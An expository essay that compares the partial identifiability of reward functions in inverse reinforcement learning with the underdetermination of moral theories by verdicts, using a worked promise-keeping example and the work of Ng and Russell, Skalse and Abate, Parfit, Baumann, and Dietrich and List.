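# Reward Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the Underdetermination of Moral Principles

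## Inferring values from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that aims to infer what an agent values from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, a number for each step the agent can take, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most of it. In the inverse problem, the behaviour is given and the reward is unknown. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) mentions uses ranging from studying animals to teaching machines by demonstration, and relates the field to revealed preference, the idea in economics and psychology that people's choices show what they prefer.

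Moral philosophers face a similar question. They start with verdicts, which are judgments that a particular act in a particular case is right, wrong, permissible, or better than another. They then look for the moral principle behind the verdicts, a general statement that yields them and is meant to explain why they hold.

Suppose a woman keeps a promise even though it disadvantages her, and everyone who hears the story judges that she did right. Different reward functions could explain her choice, and different moral principles could explain the judgment. In both cases, one explanation is that broken promises destroy trust, and another is that a promise is binding whatever the consequences. Both explanations imply that she should keep the promise, though they disagree about what matters. Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved exactly how much reward functions can differ without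 producing different choices. No comparably precise result exists for moral principles, though philosophers have long argued over whether rival theories could agree on every case.

### A promise as a decision process

The theory models choice in a simplified way, as a Markov decision process. An agent is always in one of a finite number of states, and each state offers a finite number of actions. A transition function gives the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the description of the state must include anything in the past that matters. For example, the state "promise due" includes the fact that the woman gave her word last month.

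From that state she has two actions. "Keep" always leads to the state "trust kept", and "break" always leads to "trust lost". From either state, one forced step ends the story. The standard formalism has no final time step, so the ending is represented by a terminal state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines this as a state that leads only back to itself and gives zero reward each time.

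A reward function assigns a number to each step, which consists of a state, an action and the next state. Many economists let the reward depend only on the state and action. Within one fixed environment this gives the same values, because the reward can be averaged over the possible next states, but the averaged reward is valid only for that environment's transition function. The last element is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward for each step into the future. In the example it is 0.9, so a reward of 10 counts as 9 today if it is one step away and 8.1 if it is two steps away.

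Two reward functions for the woman with the promise both give her 4 immediately for breaking it, which could represent the money she saves or a free afternoon. The outcome reward places the remaining value on the trust that results from keeping the promise, giving 10 when she leaves the state "trust kept". The act reward instead gives 9 for the act of keeping the promise, whatever follows.

| Step | Outcome reward | Act reward |
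|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | 0 | 9 |
| Break the promise | 4 | 4 |
| Leave "trust kept" | 10 | 0 |
| Leave "trust lost" | 0 | 0 |

To compare the actions, add up what each brings now and later. The value of an action, its Q-value, is the expected total of discounted rewards if the agent takes that action now and chooses as well as possible afterwards. In symbols, with $R$ for the reward function and $\gamma$ for the discount factor,

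$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,V(s')\big],\qquad V(s)=\max_a Q(s,a),$$

where the expectation runs over the next states $s'$ that the transition function allows, and $V(s)$, the value of a state, is the value of the best action in it. Under the outcome reward, keeping is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Under the act reward it is worth 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9. Breaking is worth 4 + 0.9 × 0 = 4 under both.

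A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. An optimal policy puts all its probability on actions with the highest Q-value, and here the only such policy is "keep". It leads by 5 under both rewards. The margins match by design, because a reward of 10 has been moved one step earlier and reduced to 9. This change is an instance of a general transformation.

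The state "trust kept" has a value of 10 under the outcome reward and 0 under the act reward. A person who cares about trust has yet to receive her reward when she reaches that state, while a person who cares about the act of keeping her word has already received it. But neither makes a choice in that state, so their behavior there cannot show which reward each of them has.

### From conduct back to reward

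Skalse and Abate loosely describe the inverse problem this way. An observer sees a policy that came from an unknown reward function, relative to some transition function and discount factor that the observer may or may not know. The task is to find a reward function as similar as possible, in some relevant sense, to the true one.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function by watching an optimal controller. Economists took up related problems in the 1970s, in work known as dynamic discrete choice. The usual reference point in machine learning is Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which aims to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.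 *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both literatures and finds that they began separately but arrived at much the same mathematics.

Past behaviour is a poor guide to what people will do when circumstances change, so it is useful to infer the reward behind their choices. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest tax rates on new cars. The rate has varied so little that past data provide almost no evidence of what drivers would do under a lower one. In 2022, Gillingham and colleagues addressed this by estimating the preferences that best explained how Danes buy and trade cars, then computing what people with those preferences would do under other taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut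 emissions. The forecast is credible only if the estimated preferences are correct, which a good fit to past behaviour does not guarantee.

An observer can infer reward from conduct only by assuming something about how reward produces conduct. This assumption, called the behavioural model, is formally a function from reward functions to policies. In the simplest model, the agent always picks an action with the highest Q-value. Since people make mistakes, many researchers prefer a noisier model, Boltzmann rationality, in which the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of the product of its Q-value and a fixed precision. With a precision of 0.5, the woman in the example keeps her promise about 92.4% of the time, because $e^{4.5}/(e^{4.5}+e^{2})\approx 0.924$. In a third common model, maximum causal entropy, the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness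 in its choices. When there is only one choice to make, this model gives the same probabilities as the Boltzmann formula, provided the weight on the bonus is one over the precision (here, 2).

Economists derive the maximum-causal-entropy formula from a different assumption. In the models that Rawat and Rust describe, the person always chooses the best action, but her choices look random because they depend partly on temporary circumstances that the observer cannot see. The woman's lapses could reflect either a taste for variety or days when something came up, and both readings give the same probabilities.

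What an observer infers from choices depends heavily on the behavioural model. Suppose an observer learns that someone in the woman's position keeps exactly nine promises in ten. If the observer assumes she always picks a best action, keeping and breaking must be worth the same to her, since a maximiser would do both only if they were tied. If the observer instead assumes Boltzmann rationality with a precision of 0.5, keeping is worth more by about 4.4. The same data therefore lead to different conclusions about whether she cares. Skalse and Abate grant that every model in use is too simple, and remark that a complete account of how human preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. Even an observer with the right model, though, would still have much to be unsure of.

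### Ambiguity that more data cannot remove

Some of the uncertainty comes from having too little evidence. If an observer watches the woman who keeps 92.4% of her promises face ten of them, there is roughly a 45% chance that she keeps all ten, in which case nothing in the record distinguishes her from a person who would never break her word. Over a thousand promises, the share she keeps will very probably fall within two percentage points of the true rate, so the problem mostly disappears. Cao and colleagues make the general point with a simple estimator, which divides the number of times the agent took each action in a state by the number of visits to that state. If every state recurs indefinitely, these fractions converge on the agent's actual policy. Counting recovers the transition function in the same way, provided that every action in every state also recurs indefinitely.

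Even an observer who knows the policy exactly cannot tell the outcome reward from the act reward, because both yield a rate of 92.4%. Watching another million promises fall due would only confirm that figure. As Skalse and colleagues observe, when two reward functions induce exactly the same behaviour, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. Cao and colleagues divide the problem into estimating the policy from observed actions and inferring the reward from the policy, and show that the second task remains underdetermined even with perfect knowledge of the policy. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) attributes this failure to the model rather than to any particular estimator, so a better algorithm would not help.

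Most of the theorems concern this ambiguity in the limit of unlimited data, and they share a framework. Skalse and Abate treat a source of data as a function $f$ from reward functions to data. If the true reward is $R^*$, the observer receives $f(R^*)$ and, with unlimited data, will settle on some reward $R_H$ with $f(R_H)=f(R^*)$, though the data don't favor any one such $R_H$ over the others. The function $f$ sorts reward functions into classes whose members would all produce the same data. Members of one class are observationally equivalent, and the reward is identifiable up to that class, meaning that the data determine the class but not which member is the true reward. When the observer watches only what the woman does about her promise, the outcome reward and the act reward fall in the same class, along with a great many others. The table above has four numbers to fill in for each reward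 function, and her conduct supplies only the rate at which she keeps her word.

In practice, algorithms return a single reward function only because someone has added a convention for choosing one from the class of rewards that explain the behaviour equally well. The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the convention explicit. It first learns the policy, then recovers a "normalized" reward from it, and its error analysis separates the errors of the two stages. More data should shrink both errors but has no bearing on the normalisation, which is a convention rather than an estimate.

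Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants the reward for. Rawat and Rust describe a model of drivers' route preferences, built on 110 million Google Maps trips, that improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Any other reward function that ranked the routes identically would have worked as well for recommending routes on the same roads. Similarly, someone who only wants to predict whether the woman will keep her next promise, in circumstances like the last, can use either reward, but someone who wants to know what she cares about has learned very little. Skalse and Abate make the same distinction and say they are mainly interested in the second use, where it is crucial that the inferred preferences are the agent's own.

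Unlimited data is a stranger idealisation for people than for machines. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* considers learning a function that captures what humans care about from their behaviour. It assumes unlimited data, including observations of a person placed in any simulated environment with false memories of her life so far. One commenter objected that a person with different experiences would end up with different values, so the data would describe many different people. The reply was that one could start from the person as she is now, memories included, and vary only what happens next. That may be enough for the thought experiment, but it concedes that a person's values depend on the life she has lived.

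The moral counterpart of the idealisation is a judge who has given a verdict on every case that anyone could describe. If two principles fit all of those verdicts, no further case could decide between them. In the promise example, the observer is already in this position for the one choice on offer, because keeping the promise is worth 9 and breaking it 4 under both the outcome reward and the act reward. To tell the two rewards apart, the observer would need another kind of evidence, which later sections cover. It might come from a world in which keeping a promise no longer preserves trust, or from asking the woman to compare two whole courses of events.

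## Moral theories that agree on every verdict

Most philosophers would want a moral theory to explain all of the judge's verdicts, not just match them. Textbooks usually present the main traditions as offering different explanations that lead to different verdicts. Kantians appeal to autonomy and respect for persons, consequentialists to the value of outcomes, and contractualists to what people could agree on.

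The philosopher Marius Baumann, in *The Underdetermination of Moral Theories*, calls this the Textbook View and suggests that half of it may be wrong, because theories could agree about which acts are right and still conflict about what makes them right. The verdicts would then fit two or more incompatible explanations, and so underdetermine the theory. This problem arises even if everybody agrees about every case. Baumann distinguishes it from more familiar complaints that non-moral facts cannot settle moral questions, that theories are too vague to guide action, and that people share too few moral judgments.

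He takes the model from the philosophy of science. Pierre Duhem, in 1906, and W. V. O. Quine, from 1951, argued that several theories can account for the same evidence equally well. The usual examples include the earth-centred and sun-centred accounts of planetary motion. Duhem concluded that physicists should stop claiming to uncover hidden causes and settle for an economical classification of experimental laws. Quine came to think, at least for a time, that theories with identical predictions could differ only in notation. For example, swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout physics would not create a new theory of matter. Both reactions have counterparts in ethics.

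### Parfit's three theories

Baumann's main case comes from Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011). Parfit looked for the best version of each of three moral traditions, and was willing to improve on the originals. Under his Kantian theory, people should follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will. Under his contractualist theory, which develops T. M. Scanlon's, acts are wrong if they breach principles no one could reasonably reject. Under his consequentialist theory, which applies to principles rather than single acts, people should follow the principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best.

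Parfit then argued that these are the same principles. The ones that everyone could rationally will are the ones that would make things go best, and nobody could reasonably reject them. Since each theory derives its verdicts from its principles, the three must agree on every verdict, even in cases nobody has thought of yet.

Parfit saw this as a reconciliation. Baumann (2022) argues in *Moral underdetermination and a new skeptical challenge* that the theories still disagree about why acts are wrong. All three presumably include a principle that requires the woman to keep her promise. But the Kantian thinks that breaking it would be wrong because not everyone could will a principle that allowed it, the contractualist because someone could reasonably reject such a principle, and the consequentialist because things would go worse if people accepted it. Each offers their reason as the fundamental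 explanation, so at most one of them can be correct.

The strength of the case depends on Parfit's argument, which many ethicists dispute and Baumann does not try to defend. The case also covers only three carefully chosen theories. It leaves out act-consequentialism, which Parfit rejected and which holds that each act should have the best outcome.

### What matters and how it matters

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, formalize the idea in a way that does not depend on Parfit's argument. A context $K$ is a situation in which an agent chooses from a set of available options, $[K]$, and a theory picks out the permissible ones. A theory's deontic content is the full record of which options it permits in which contexts ("deontic" refers to what is required, allowed or forbidden). It corresponds to the judge's complete list of rulings.

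Dietrich and List then add the reasons. Some properties of an option depend on the option alone, and others depend on the context as well. A vegetarian dish is vegetarian on any menu, but it may be the most calorific dish on one menu and not on another. They represent a theory by a function $N$, which picks out the properties that matter in each context, and a weighing relation $\trianglerighteq$, which ranks bundles of properties.

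To find out what is permissible, take each available option $x$ and list only those of its properties that matter in the context. Call this bundle $N(x,K)$. The option is permissible if its bundle weighs at least as much as the bundle of every available option:

$$\mathrm{Right}(K)=\{x\in[K]\;:\;N(x,K)\trianglerighteq N(y,K)\ \text{for every } y\in[K]\}.$$

In an invented case, a woman could face three situations. In the first, she has promised to help a friend move house on an ordinary Saturday, and her alternative is to stay at home. In the second, she has made the same promise, but an emergency arises in which her alternative is to drive an injured neighbour to hospital, and her friend is unforgiving. In the third, she never made a promise.

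| Situation | Option | Friend loses trust | She breaks her word | Neighbour goes untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Saturday | Help with the move | no | no | no |
| Ordinary Saturday | Stay at home | yes | yes | no |
| Emergency | Help with the move | no | no | yes |
| Emergency | Drive the neighbour | yes | yes | no |
| No promise | Help with the move | no | no | no |
| No promise | Stay at home | no | no | no |

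In a trust theory, the properties that matter are that the friend loses trust and that the neighbour goes untreated. The empty bundle ranks highest, followed by the bundle with lost trust and then the bundle with the untreated neighbour. A fidelity theory has the same ranking, with "she breaks her word" in place of "friend loses trust".

Both theories require her to help with the move on the ordinary Saturday, because an empty bundle outweighs a bundle with something bad in it. Both require her to drive the neighbour in the emergency. If she made no promise, both allow either option, since two empty bundles tie. The theories have the same deontic content but different reasons, and Dietrich and List call this the underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content.

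Adding one more case to this example makes the two theories disagree. Suppose she made a promise to a dying man, and nobody else knows about it. If she breaks it, no one loses trust in her, so the trust theory allows her to break it, but the fidelity theory still forbids it.

Other pairs of theories agree in every possible case. Dietrich and List represent ethical egoism, the theory that each person should pursue their own interest, in two ways. In one version, the relevant properties change with the chooser, so Ann's welfare matters when Ann chooses and Bob's when Bob does. In the other, the relevant property is always the welfare of whoever is choosing. Both versions permit the same acts, though on Dietrich and List's definitions the first is relativist and the second universalist. More generally, they show that if their framework can represent a theory whose relevant properties vary with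 context, that theory has a counterpart with a fixed list of relevant properties and exactly the same permissions. The properties on the fixed list may themselves depend on the context.

### Rivals made to order

Some philosophers think they can produce such a counterpart for any plausible theory by "consequentialising" it, which means building a consequentialist theory that yields the same verdicts. As Baumann describes it, they take whatever the original theory treats as morally relevant, count it as part of the act's consequences, and rank the consequences so that the verdicts match.

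In the case of the promise to the dying man, a consequentialist who cares only about trust reaches a different verdict from the fidelity theory. But if she also counts a broken promise as a bad feature of the outcome, she too concludes that the woman must keep her promise. The theories still disagree if the woman could stop two strangers from breaking their promises by breaking her own. A consequentialist who simply counts broken promises would tell her to do it, and the fidelity theory would not. The recipe removes this difference by ranking outcomes relative to the chooser, so that her own broken promise is worse, relative to her, than the two strangers' broken promises. This resembles the change from the act reward to the outcome reward, though for rewards the permitted changes have an exact mathematical description.

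Dietrich and List find that the recipe can fail if the descriptions of the options stay fixed. They borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a polite guest may take any slice of cake except the biggest. If he is offered a big, a medium and a small slice, he may take the medium or the small one. If the big slice is removed, he must take the small one. No single ranking of slices gives both results, because the medium and small slices would have to tie in the first case and the small one would have to rank higher in the second.

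Redescribing the options can avoid this problem, for example by treating "the medium slice when it was the biggest on offer" as a separate outcome. In the extreme case, each option's description includes the entire situation, so no option ever occurs twice, and a ranking that puts every permitted option above every forbidden one always fits the verdicts. Dietrich and List point out that such a ranking only restates the verdicts. They conclude that one has to decide which properties could plausibly matter before asking whether a theory can represent a set of verdicts.

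### Are they gimmicks?

Robert Nozick considered a similar manoeuvre in 1974 and dismissed it as gimmicky. In his chapter *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*, Baumann tries to clarify this complaint by looking at its scientific equivalent. The philosopher André Kukla described a way to produce a rival to any scientific theory by asserting that the theory holds whenever someone is observing and that the universe follows other laws when nobody is. Critics answered that no scientist would take such a rival seriously, that the added part is superfluous because it predicts nothing new, and that the rival is parasitic on the theory it copies.

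Baumann thinks that the comparison with Kukla's rival theories does not discredit consequentialised theories. Kukla admitted that his rival theories were bizarre, whereas many consequentialisers think that their theories are at least as good as the originals. Consequentialised theories also use notions with a respectable history in the work of Sen and the philosopher John Broome. They add no verdicts, but they are not superfluous, because they explain the verdicts differently.

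The charge of parasitism is harder to answer. Paul Hurley argues that the ranking of outcomes in such a theory can be an "explanatory fifth wheel", since the original theory's reasons have already fixed which acts are right. Baumann replies that this describes how philosophers found the theory. Someone could have reached the same ranking independently, by adjusting her judgments about outcomes and right acts until they fitted together, a method he takes from Douglas Portmore. But a ranking adjusted to fit her verdicts does not obviously explain them either, so Hurley's worry seems to survive in a weaker form. Baumann accepts that examples nobody built from a recipe would be more convincing, so Parfit's case is especially important to him.

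Another doubt is whether these theories really disagree. Jamie Dreier, himself a consequentialiser, thinks a theory and its consequentialist counterpart are notational variants because they have the same implications for action. In *Skeptical Repercussions*, another chapter of the book, Baumann compares this to Quine's treatment of the swapped electrons and molecules. Quine could rename the electron because people have no grasp of electrons apart from physical theory. But Baumann argues that people have an idea of a good outcome before they adopt any moral theory, so a Kantian who denies that her duties are all about good outcomes is denying something substantive.

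This works well for Parfit's theories but less well for the recipe, because consequentialisers need outcomes that are good *relative to* someone, and Mark Schroeder objects that he does not understand what that means. Dreier replies that a chess move can be good relative to a player's position without being good for her welfare or for the world. If Schroeder is right that the notion has no meaning outside the theory, Dreier's view that only the notation differs becomes more plausible for theories that rely on it.

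### The sceptical argument

Parfit hoped that his result would help moral realism, here the view that there are moral truths and that people can know some of them. Sceptics had long used disagreement among ethicists as evidence against it. Baumann thinks that agreement on verdicts creates a new problem, and he adapts an argument that philosophers of science use against scientific realism:

1. Even the best moral theory has a rival that yields exactly the same verdicts.
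2. At least one such rival is as believable as the original.
3. Anyone who faces two equally believable rivals should withhold belief from both.

It follows that people should withhold belief even from the best moral theory.

Baumann thinks it is easy to show that rivals exist, because at this stage they need not be plausible. The other premises need defending. But he thinks the moral sceptic has less to prove than the scientific sceptic. A theory in biology covers only biology, so one case of underdetermination there does not affect the rest of science. Moral theories usually aim to cover all of morality, so a single good rival to the best theory would be enough for the moral sceptic.

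The objection to treating theories that fit the same data as equally believable is that fit is only one of a theory's merits. Scientists also prefer theories that are simple and fit with the rest of what they know, and ethicists could do the same. In the scientific debate, Bas van Fraassen answered that simplicity is a reason to use a theory but not to think it true. Baumann prefers the milder answer that such merits may count but still not settle which theory to believe.

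Consequentialists claim as an advantage that their view never makes it wrong to do what has the best outcome. Their opponents reply that the consequentialised versions have an odd theory of value, in which my breaking a promise is far worse than your breaking one. Baumann sees no agreed way to weigh these advantages against each other. He adds that neither distinguishes between Parfit's three theories, which share their principles and seem about equally simple. New evidence is unlikely to help either. New data have often distinguished between rival scientific theories, but moral theories that share all their principles will also agree about future cases.

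Baumann says this part of the argument rests on a guess, because nobody knows which moral theory is best. He adds in a footnote that ethicists often reject a theory because they find its reasons implausible in themselves. If such judgments about general principles count as evidence, we could use them to choose between theories that give the same verdict on every case.

The objection to withholding belief is that one of the theories may be true even if nobody can ever find out which. The number of stars in the universe is either even or odd, whether or not anyone can count them. Baumann accepts this for stars, since distance and poor instruments explain our ignorance. He finds it much less plausible that everyone who speaks a language could remain forever ignorant of a word's correct meaning, and he thinks moral explanations are more like meanings. They concern everyday life, and nothing comparable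 to distance prevents us from knowing them. Here he follows Crispin Wright.

A philosopher could still claim to know the right explanation by direct intuition. But she would have to admit that no verdict favors her theory over its rivals, that it has no other advantage, and that equally well-informed people disagree with her. Baumann thinks this is too much to accept. A realist might question the comparison with meanings, though, because people also use whole numbers every day, and it is not absurd to suppose that some truths about them cannot be proved.

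The 2022 article also considers a reply that applies only to ethics. A realist could give up on explaining the verdicts and still accept them, perhaps with more confidence now that three theories support them. Baumann denies that the convergence adds support, because at most one of the theories is true and agreement from a false theory confirms nothing. This seems too hasty, because the convergence gives someone who is confident that one of the three is true, but doesn't know which, reason to be confident in the verdicts they share.

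Baumann also makes a stronger point, that a realist who claims to know which acts are right but gives up on knowing why must explain why this position still counts as realism. The position parallels van Fraassen's view in the philosophy of science that people should believe only what a theory implies about observable things, which counts as a form of anti-realism. Baumann's argument depends on accepting the verdicts, since the rival theories are equally good only because they fit the verdicts equally well.

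## What optimal choices leave open

Philosophers needed some effort to find moral theories that agree on every verdict, but reward functions that agree on every choice are much easier to find. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the paper that introduced inverse reinforcement learning, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called this problem degeneracy, meaning that the observed behaviour is optimal for a large set of reward functions. Cao and colleagues credit Russell with noticing the problem in 1998.

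Ng and Russell used the simplest model of behaviour, in which the agent always picks a best action, and assumed that reward depends only on the agent's current state. Under those assumptions, a single inequality describes every reward function consistent with the agent's behaviour.

### The rewards that fit a policy

Number the states, and write the unknown rewards as a column of numbers $R$, one per state. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix whose row for each state lists the probabilities of the next state when the agent takes her usual action there. Let $P_a$ be the same matrix for some other action $a$, and let $I$ be the identity matrix. The agent's policy is optimal exactly when, for every alternative $a$,

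$$(P_\pi-P_a)\,(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\;\succeq\;0,$$

where $\succeq 0$ means that no entry of the resulting column is negative.

The part on the right, $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$, equals the infinite sum $R+\gamma P_\pi R+\gamma^2P_\pi^2R+\dots$. It gives the value of each state, which is the total discounted reward an agent expects from that state onward if she follows her policy. Multiplying by $P_\pi-P_a$ compares the expected value of the next state under her policy's action with its expected value under the alternative. The reward for the present state cancels because she collects it whichever action she takes. So the inequality holds when she could never gain by departing from her policy for one step and then returning to it. In that case no series of departures helps either, so the policy is optimal.

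In the promise example, a reward that depends only on the state cannot assign 4 to the act of breaking the promise. The nearest equivalent assigns 4/0.9, or about 4.44, to the state "trust lost", which has a value of 4 when she decides. Let $x$ be the reward for "trust kept". She has a real choice only in the state "promise due", so every other row of $P_\pi-P_a$ is zero. The row for "promise due" has a 1 under "trust kept" and a −1 under "trust lost", so the inequality reduces to $x\ge 4.44$.

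At exactly 4.44 she would be indifferent. If she always keeps her promise because she strictly prefers to, any value above 4.44 fits, whether 5, 10 or a million. The observer can set this bound only by already knowing what breaking the promise was worth to her. Without that knowledge, the observer can infer only that she values "trust kept" at least as much as "trust lost".

An observer who restricts rewards to states rules out one of the two explanations of her conduct before watching her do anything. The act reward gives 9 for the keeping itself, and a state-only reward cannot represent that unless someone redescribes the states to include how she got there.

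The inequality also has an unwanted solution in which every reward is zero, which makes the left-hand side zero in every row, for every environment and policy. The Gradient's introductory article *Learning from humans* includes this solution in its account of the method. The zero reward fits an agent who keeps her promises and one who breaks them all, because if she cares about nothing, every course of action is equally good.

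### Picking one

To get a useful answer, Ng and Russell added heuristics, mainly choosing the reward function that separates the observed policy most sharply from its competitors. Their method finds the gap in each state between the value of the observed action and that of the next-best one, and maximises the sum of these gaps. The rewards need a limit, because doubling a reward function doubles every gap. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) present a cap on the size of each reward as the fix. The method also subtracts a penalty, a constant $\lambda$ times the total size of the rewards, which favours reward functions that are zero in most states. With the cap and the penalty, the problem becomes a linear program, which computers solve efficiently.

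Suppose the observer knows that breaking is worth 4 and caps rewards at 10. The gap in "promise due" is $0.9x-4$ and the penalty on $x$ is $\lambda x$, so the method looks for the $x$ that maximises

$$(0.9-\lambda)\,x-4 .$$

If $\lambda$ is below 0.9, the answer is the largest $x$ allowed, which is 10. This is the outcome reward, but the method finds it only because the cap is 10. With a cap of 100 it would return 100. If $\lambda$ is above 0.9, the answer is the smallest $x$ that fits, 4.44, at which the woman is indifferent between keeping and breaking her word. Her behavior is the same in both cases, so the estimate of how much she values trust moves from one end of the range to the other only because the observer changed $\lambda$.

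The agent in Ng and Russell's model never slips, so her conduct is the same whether the gap between keeping and breaking is 5 or 500. This woman's perfect record would be some evidence of a large gap if we assumed instead an agent who slips more often when less is at stake, because someone for whom the two were nearly equal would then presumably slip now and then.

The Indian Institute of Science lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that later researchers have replaced the margin with other secondary objectives, depending on the application. Each objective is a further assumption about what the woman values.

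### The complete answer

Skalse and Abate describe the full set of fitting rewards without the restriction to states, building on the earlier paper by Skalse and colleagues. They use a class of changes that they call optimality-preserving transformations. Take a reward function $R_1$ and a candidate replacement $R_2$. The two differ by such a transformation if there is some function $\psi$, giving one number to each state, such that for every state $s$ and action $a$

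$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,S')+\gamma\,\psi(S')\big]\;\le\;\psi(s),$$

with equality exactly when $a$ is a best action in $s$ under $R_1$. The expectation runs over the possible next states $S'$. Their theorem is that two reward functions have the same optimal policies, in a given environment with a given discount factor, if and only if they differ in this way.

The proof starts from the fact that every state has at least one best action under $R_1$. In every state, the left-hand side therefore reaches $\psi(s)$ for some action and never exceeds it, so $\psi(s)$ is the maximum over actions of expected reward plus discounted future $\psi$. This equation defines the value of a state under $R_2$ and has only one solution, so $\psi$ is the value function of $R_2$. The best actions under $R_2$ are then the ones that reach equality, which are the best actions under $R_1$. Conversely, if the two rewards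 share their best actions, the value function of $R_2$ serves as $\psi$.

What makes the result striking is that $\psi$ is free. Anyone can build a rival to a reward function by assigning whatever values they like to the states and then filling in rewards to match. Each best action must get an expected reward of $\psi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(S')]$, and every other action can get any amount below the corresponding figure. In the promise example, the terminal state pays nothing and must have a value of 0. Keep the value of "trust lost" at 0 as well, and the other two states leave room for very different people:

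| Reward function | Value of "promise due" | Value of "trust kept" | Keep | Break | Leave "trust kept" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 9 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Act reward | 9 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Enormous value on trust | 900 | 1,000 | 0 | 4 | 1,000 |
| Guilt only | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Grudging | −50 | 0 | −50 | −60 | 0 |

The woman with the guilt reward gets nothing from keeping her promises and keeps them to avoid a small pang of guilt. The grudging woman is miserable when she keeps a promise and slightly more miserable when she breaks one. All five always keep their word. The outcome reward and the act reward are special in having the same margin between keeping and breaking a promise, and a change called potential shaping turns one into the other. Optimal choices do not determine the size of the margin either.

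Counting the free numbers shows how little the choices determine. The example has four rewards: for keeping, for breaking, and for leaving each of the two trust states. Someone constructing a rival reward function that fits the same choices can also set four numbers: three state values and the margin by which breaking falls short. The same count holds in any environment where each state has a single best action and reward depends only on state and action. Observing the policy rules out many reward functions, but it does not exactly fix any reward or any relation between rewards. An agent who is indifferent between keeping and breaking reveals more in this respect, because a tie gives an equation rather than an inequality.

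### The return of the zero reward

The table omits the zero reward, which the theorem excludes. Under the zero reward, breaking a promise is also a best action, so the set of best actions is larger than under the outcome reward. Ng and Russell's inequality allows the zero reward because it requires only that the observed action be among the best. Skalse and Abate's theorem assumes that the observer sees every best action in every state, so if breaking were as good as keeping, the observer would see the woman break some promises.

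To infer from a woman's perfect promise-keeping that she cares about promises, we have to assume that she would sometimes break them if she didn't care. That is a strong assumption, because a woman who didn't care either way might keep her promises out of habit. Skalse and Abate consider agents who always choose a best action but sometimes never choose others that are equally good. They prove that the choices of such agents do not determine even which policies are optimal. If people choose this way, a perfect record of keeping promises could come from a woman who cares or from one who doesn't.

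Rawat and Rust point out that, generically, only one action attains the maximum, so a reward function picked at random would almost never produce a tie. An observer who excludes the zero reward for this reason is relying on a view about which reward functions are likely. Without such a view, no number of kept promises could exclude it.

### How bad are the alternatives?

As with the Google Maps routes, we can use any reward function in the class to compute an optimal policy in the same environment. But the choice of reward function can matter when we compare policies that are not optimal.

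With one choice between two actions, knowing which is better is enough to rank every policy. If keeping a promise is better than breaking it, then the more often the woman keeps her promises, the better. This no longer holds with three actions. Suppose she has promised to help a friend move house, and she can help, telephone the day before to cancel, or not turn up. Helping is worth 9 in total and not turning up is worth 4. Cancelling might be worth 6 if she hates the thought of her friend waiting on the pavement with the boxes, or 2 if she dreads the telephone call. She helps in either case, so an observer who sees only that she always helps can't tell how much cancelling is worth to her. But always cancelling is better than never turning up in the first case and worse in the second.

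Skalse and Abate prove that, except in an environment with one state and two actions, there are always reward functions that have the same best actions but rank the remaining policies differently. Sometimes the best actions do determine the ranking. If the woman sometimes helps, sometimes calls off and never fails to turn up, then helping and calling off are tied and failing to turn up is worse, which settles the ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate call such cases marginal. They also measure the distance between reward functions in a way that limits how much an agent can lose by pursuing one when the other is correct. They have not calculated how far apart two reward functions with the same optimal policies can be, but they expect the distance to be large in most environments.

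The ranking matters because learning algorithms seldom reach the optimum. Suppose a program works for the first woman but has learned the second woman's reward. The mistake does no harm if the program always helps, but a half-trained version that has to choose between two bad policies will leave the friend on the pavement.

### Verdicts about the right act

Many moral verdicts, like optimal choices, identify the right act without ranking the others. "She should help with the move" leaves open whether cancelling is worse than failing to turn up. Deontic content, in Dietrich and List's sense, also omits this ranking. A theory that treats cancelling as a small lapse and failing to turn up as a serious one therefore yields the same verdict in this case as a theory that reverses them.

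The zero reward also has a moral counterpart, a theory on which everything is permitted. If a judge rules only that the woman was permitted to keep her promise, the ruling fits this theory. A ruling that she was required to keep it excludes the theory, because it implies that the alternatives were wrong. Dietrich and List avoid the problem as Skalse and Abate do, by assuming a record of every permissible option.

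The ancient Stoics held that all wrong acts are equally wrong. A Stoic and a neighbour who thinks murder far worse than a broken promise could agree about the right act whenever one was available, but they would disagree about how much to blame someone who did wrong. Applied to ethics, Ng and Russell's margin heuristic would favour whichever theory condemned the alternatives to the right act most harshly. Few people would treat harshness as evidence that a moral theory is true, and the heuristic provides no better evidence about the woman's values.

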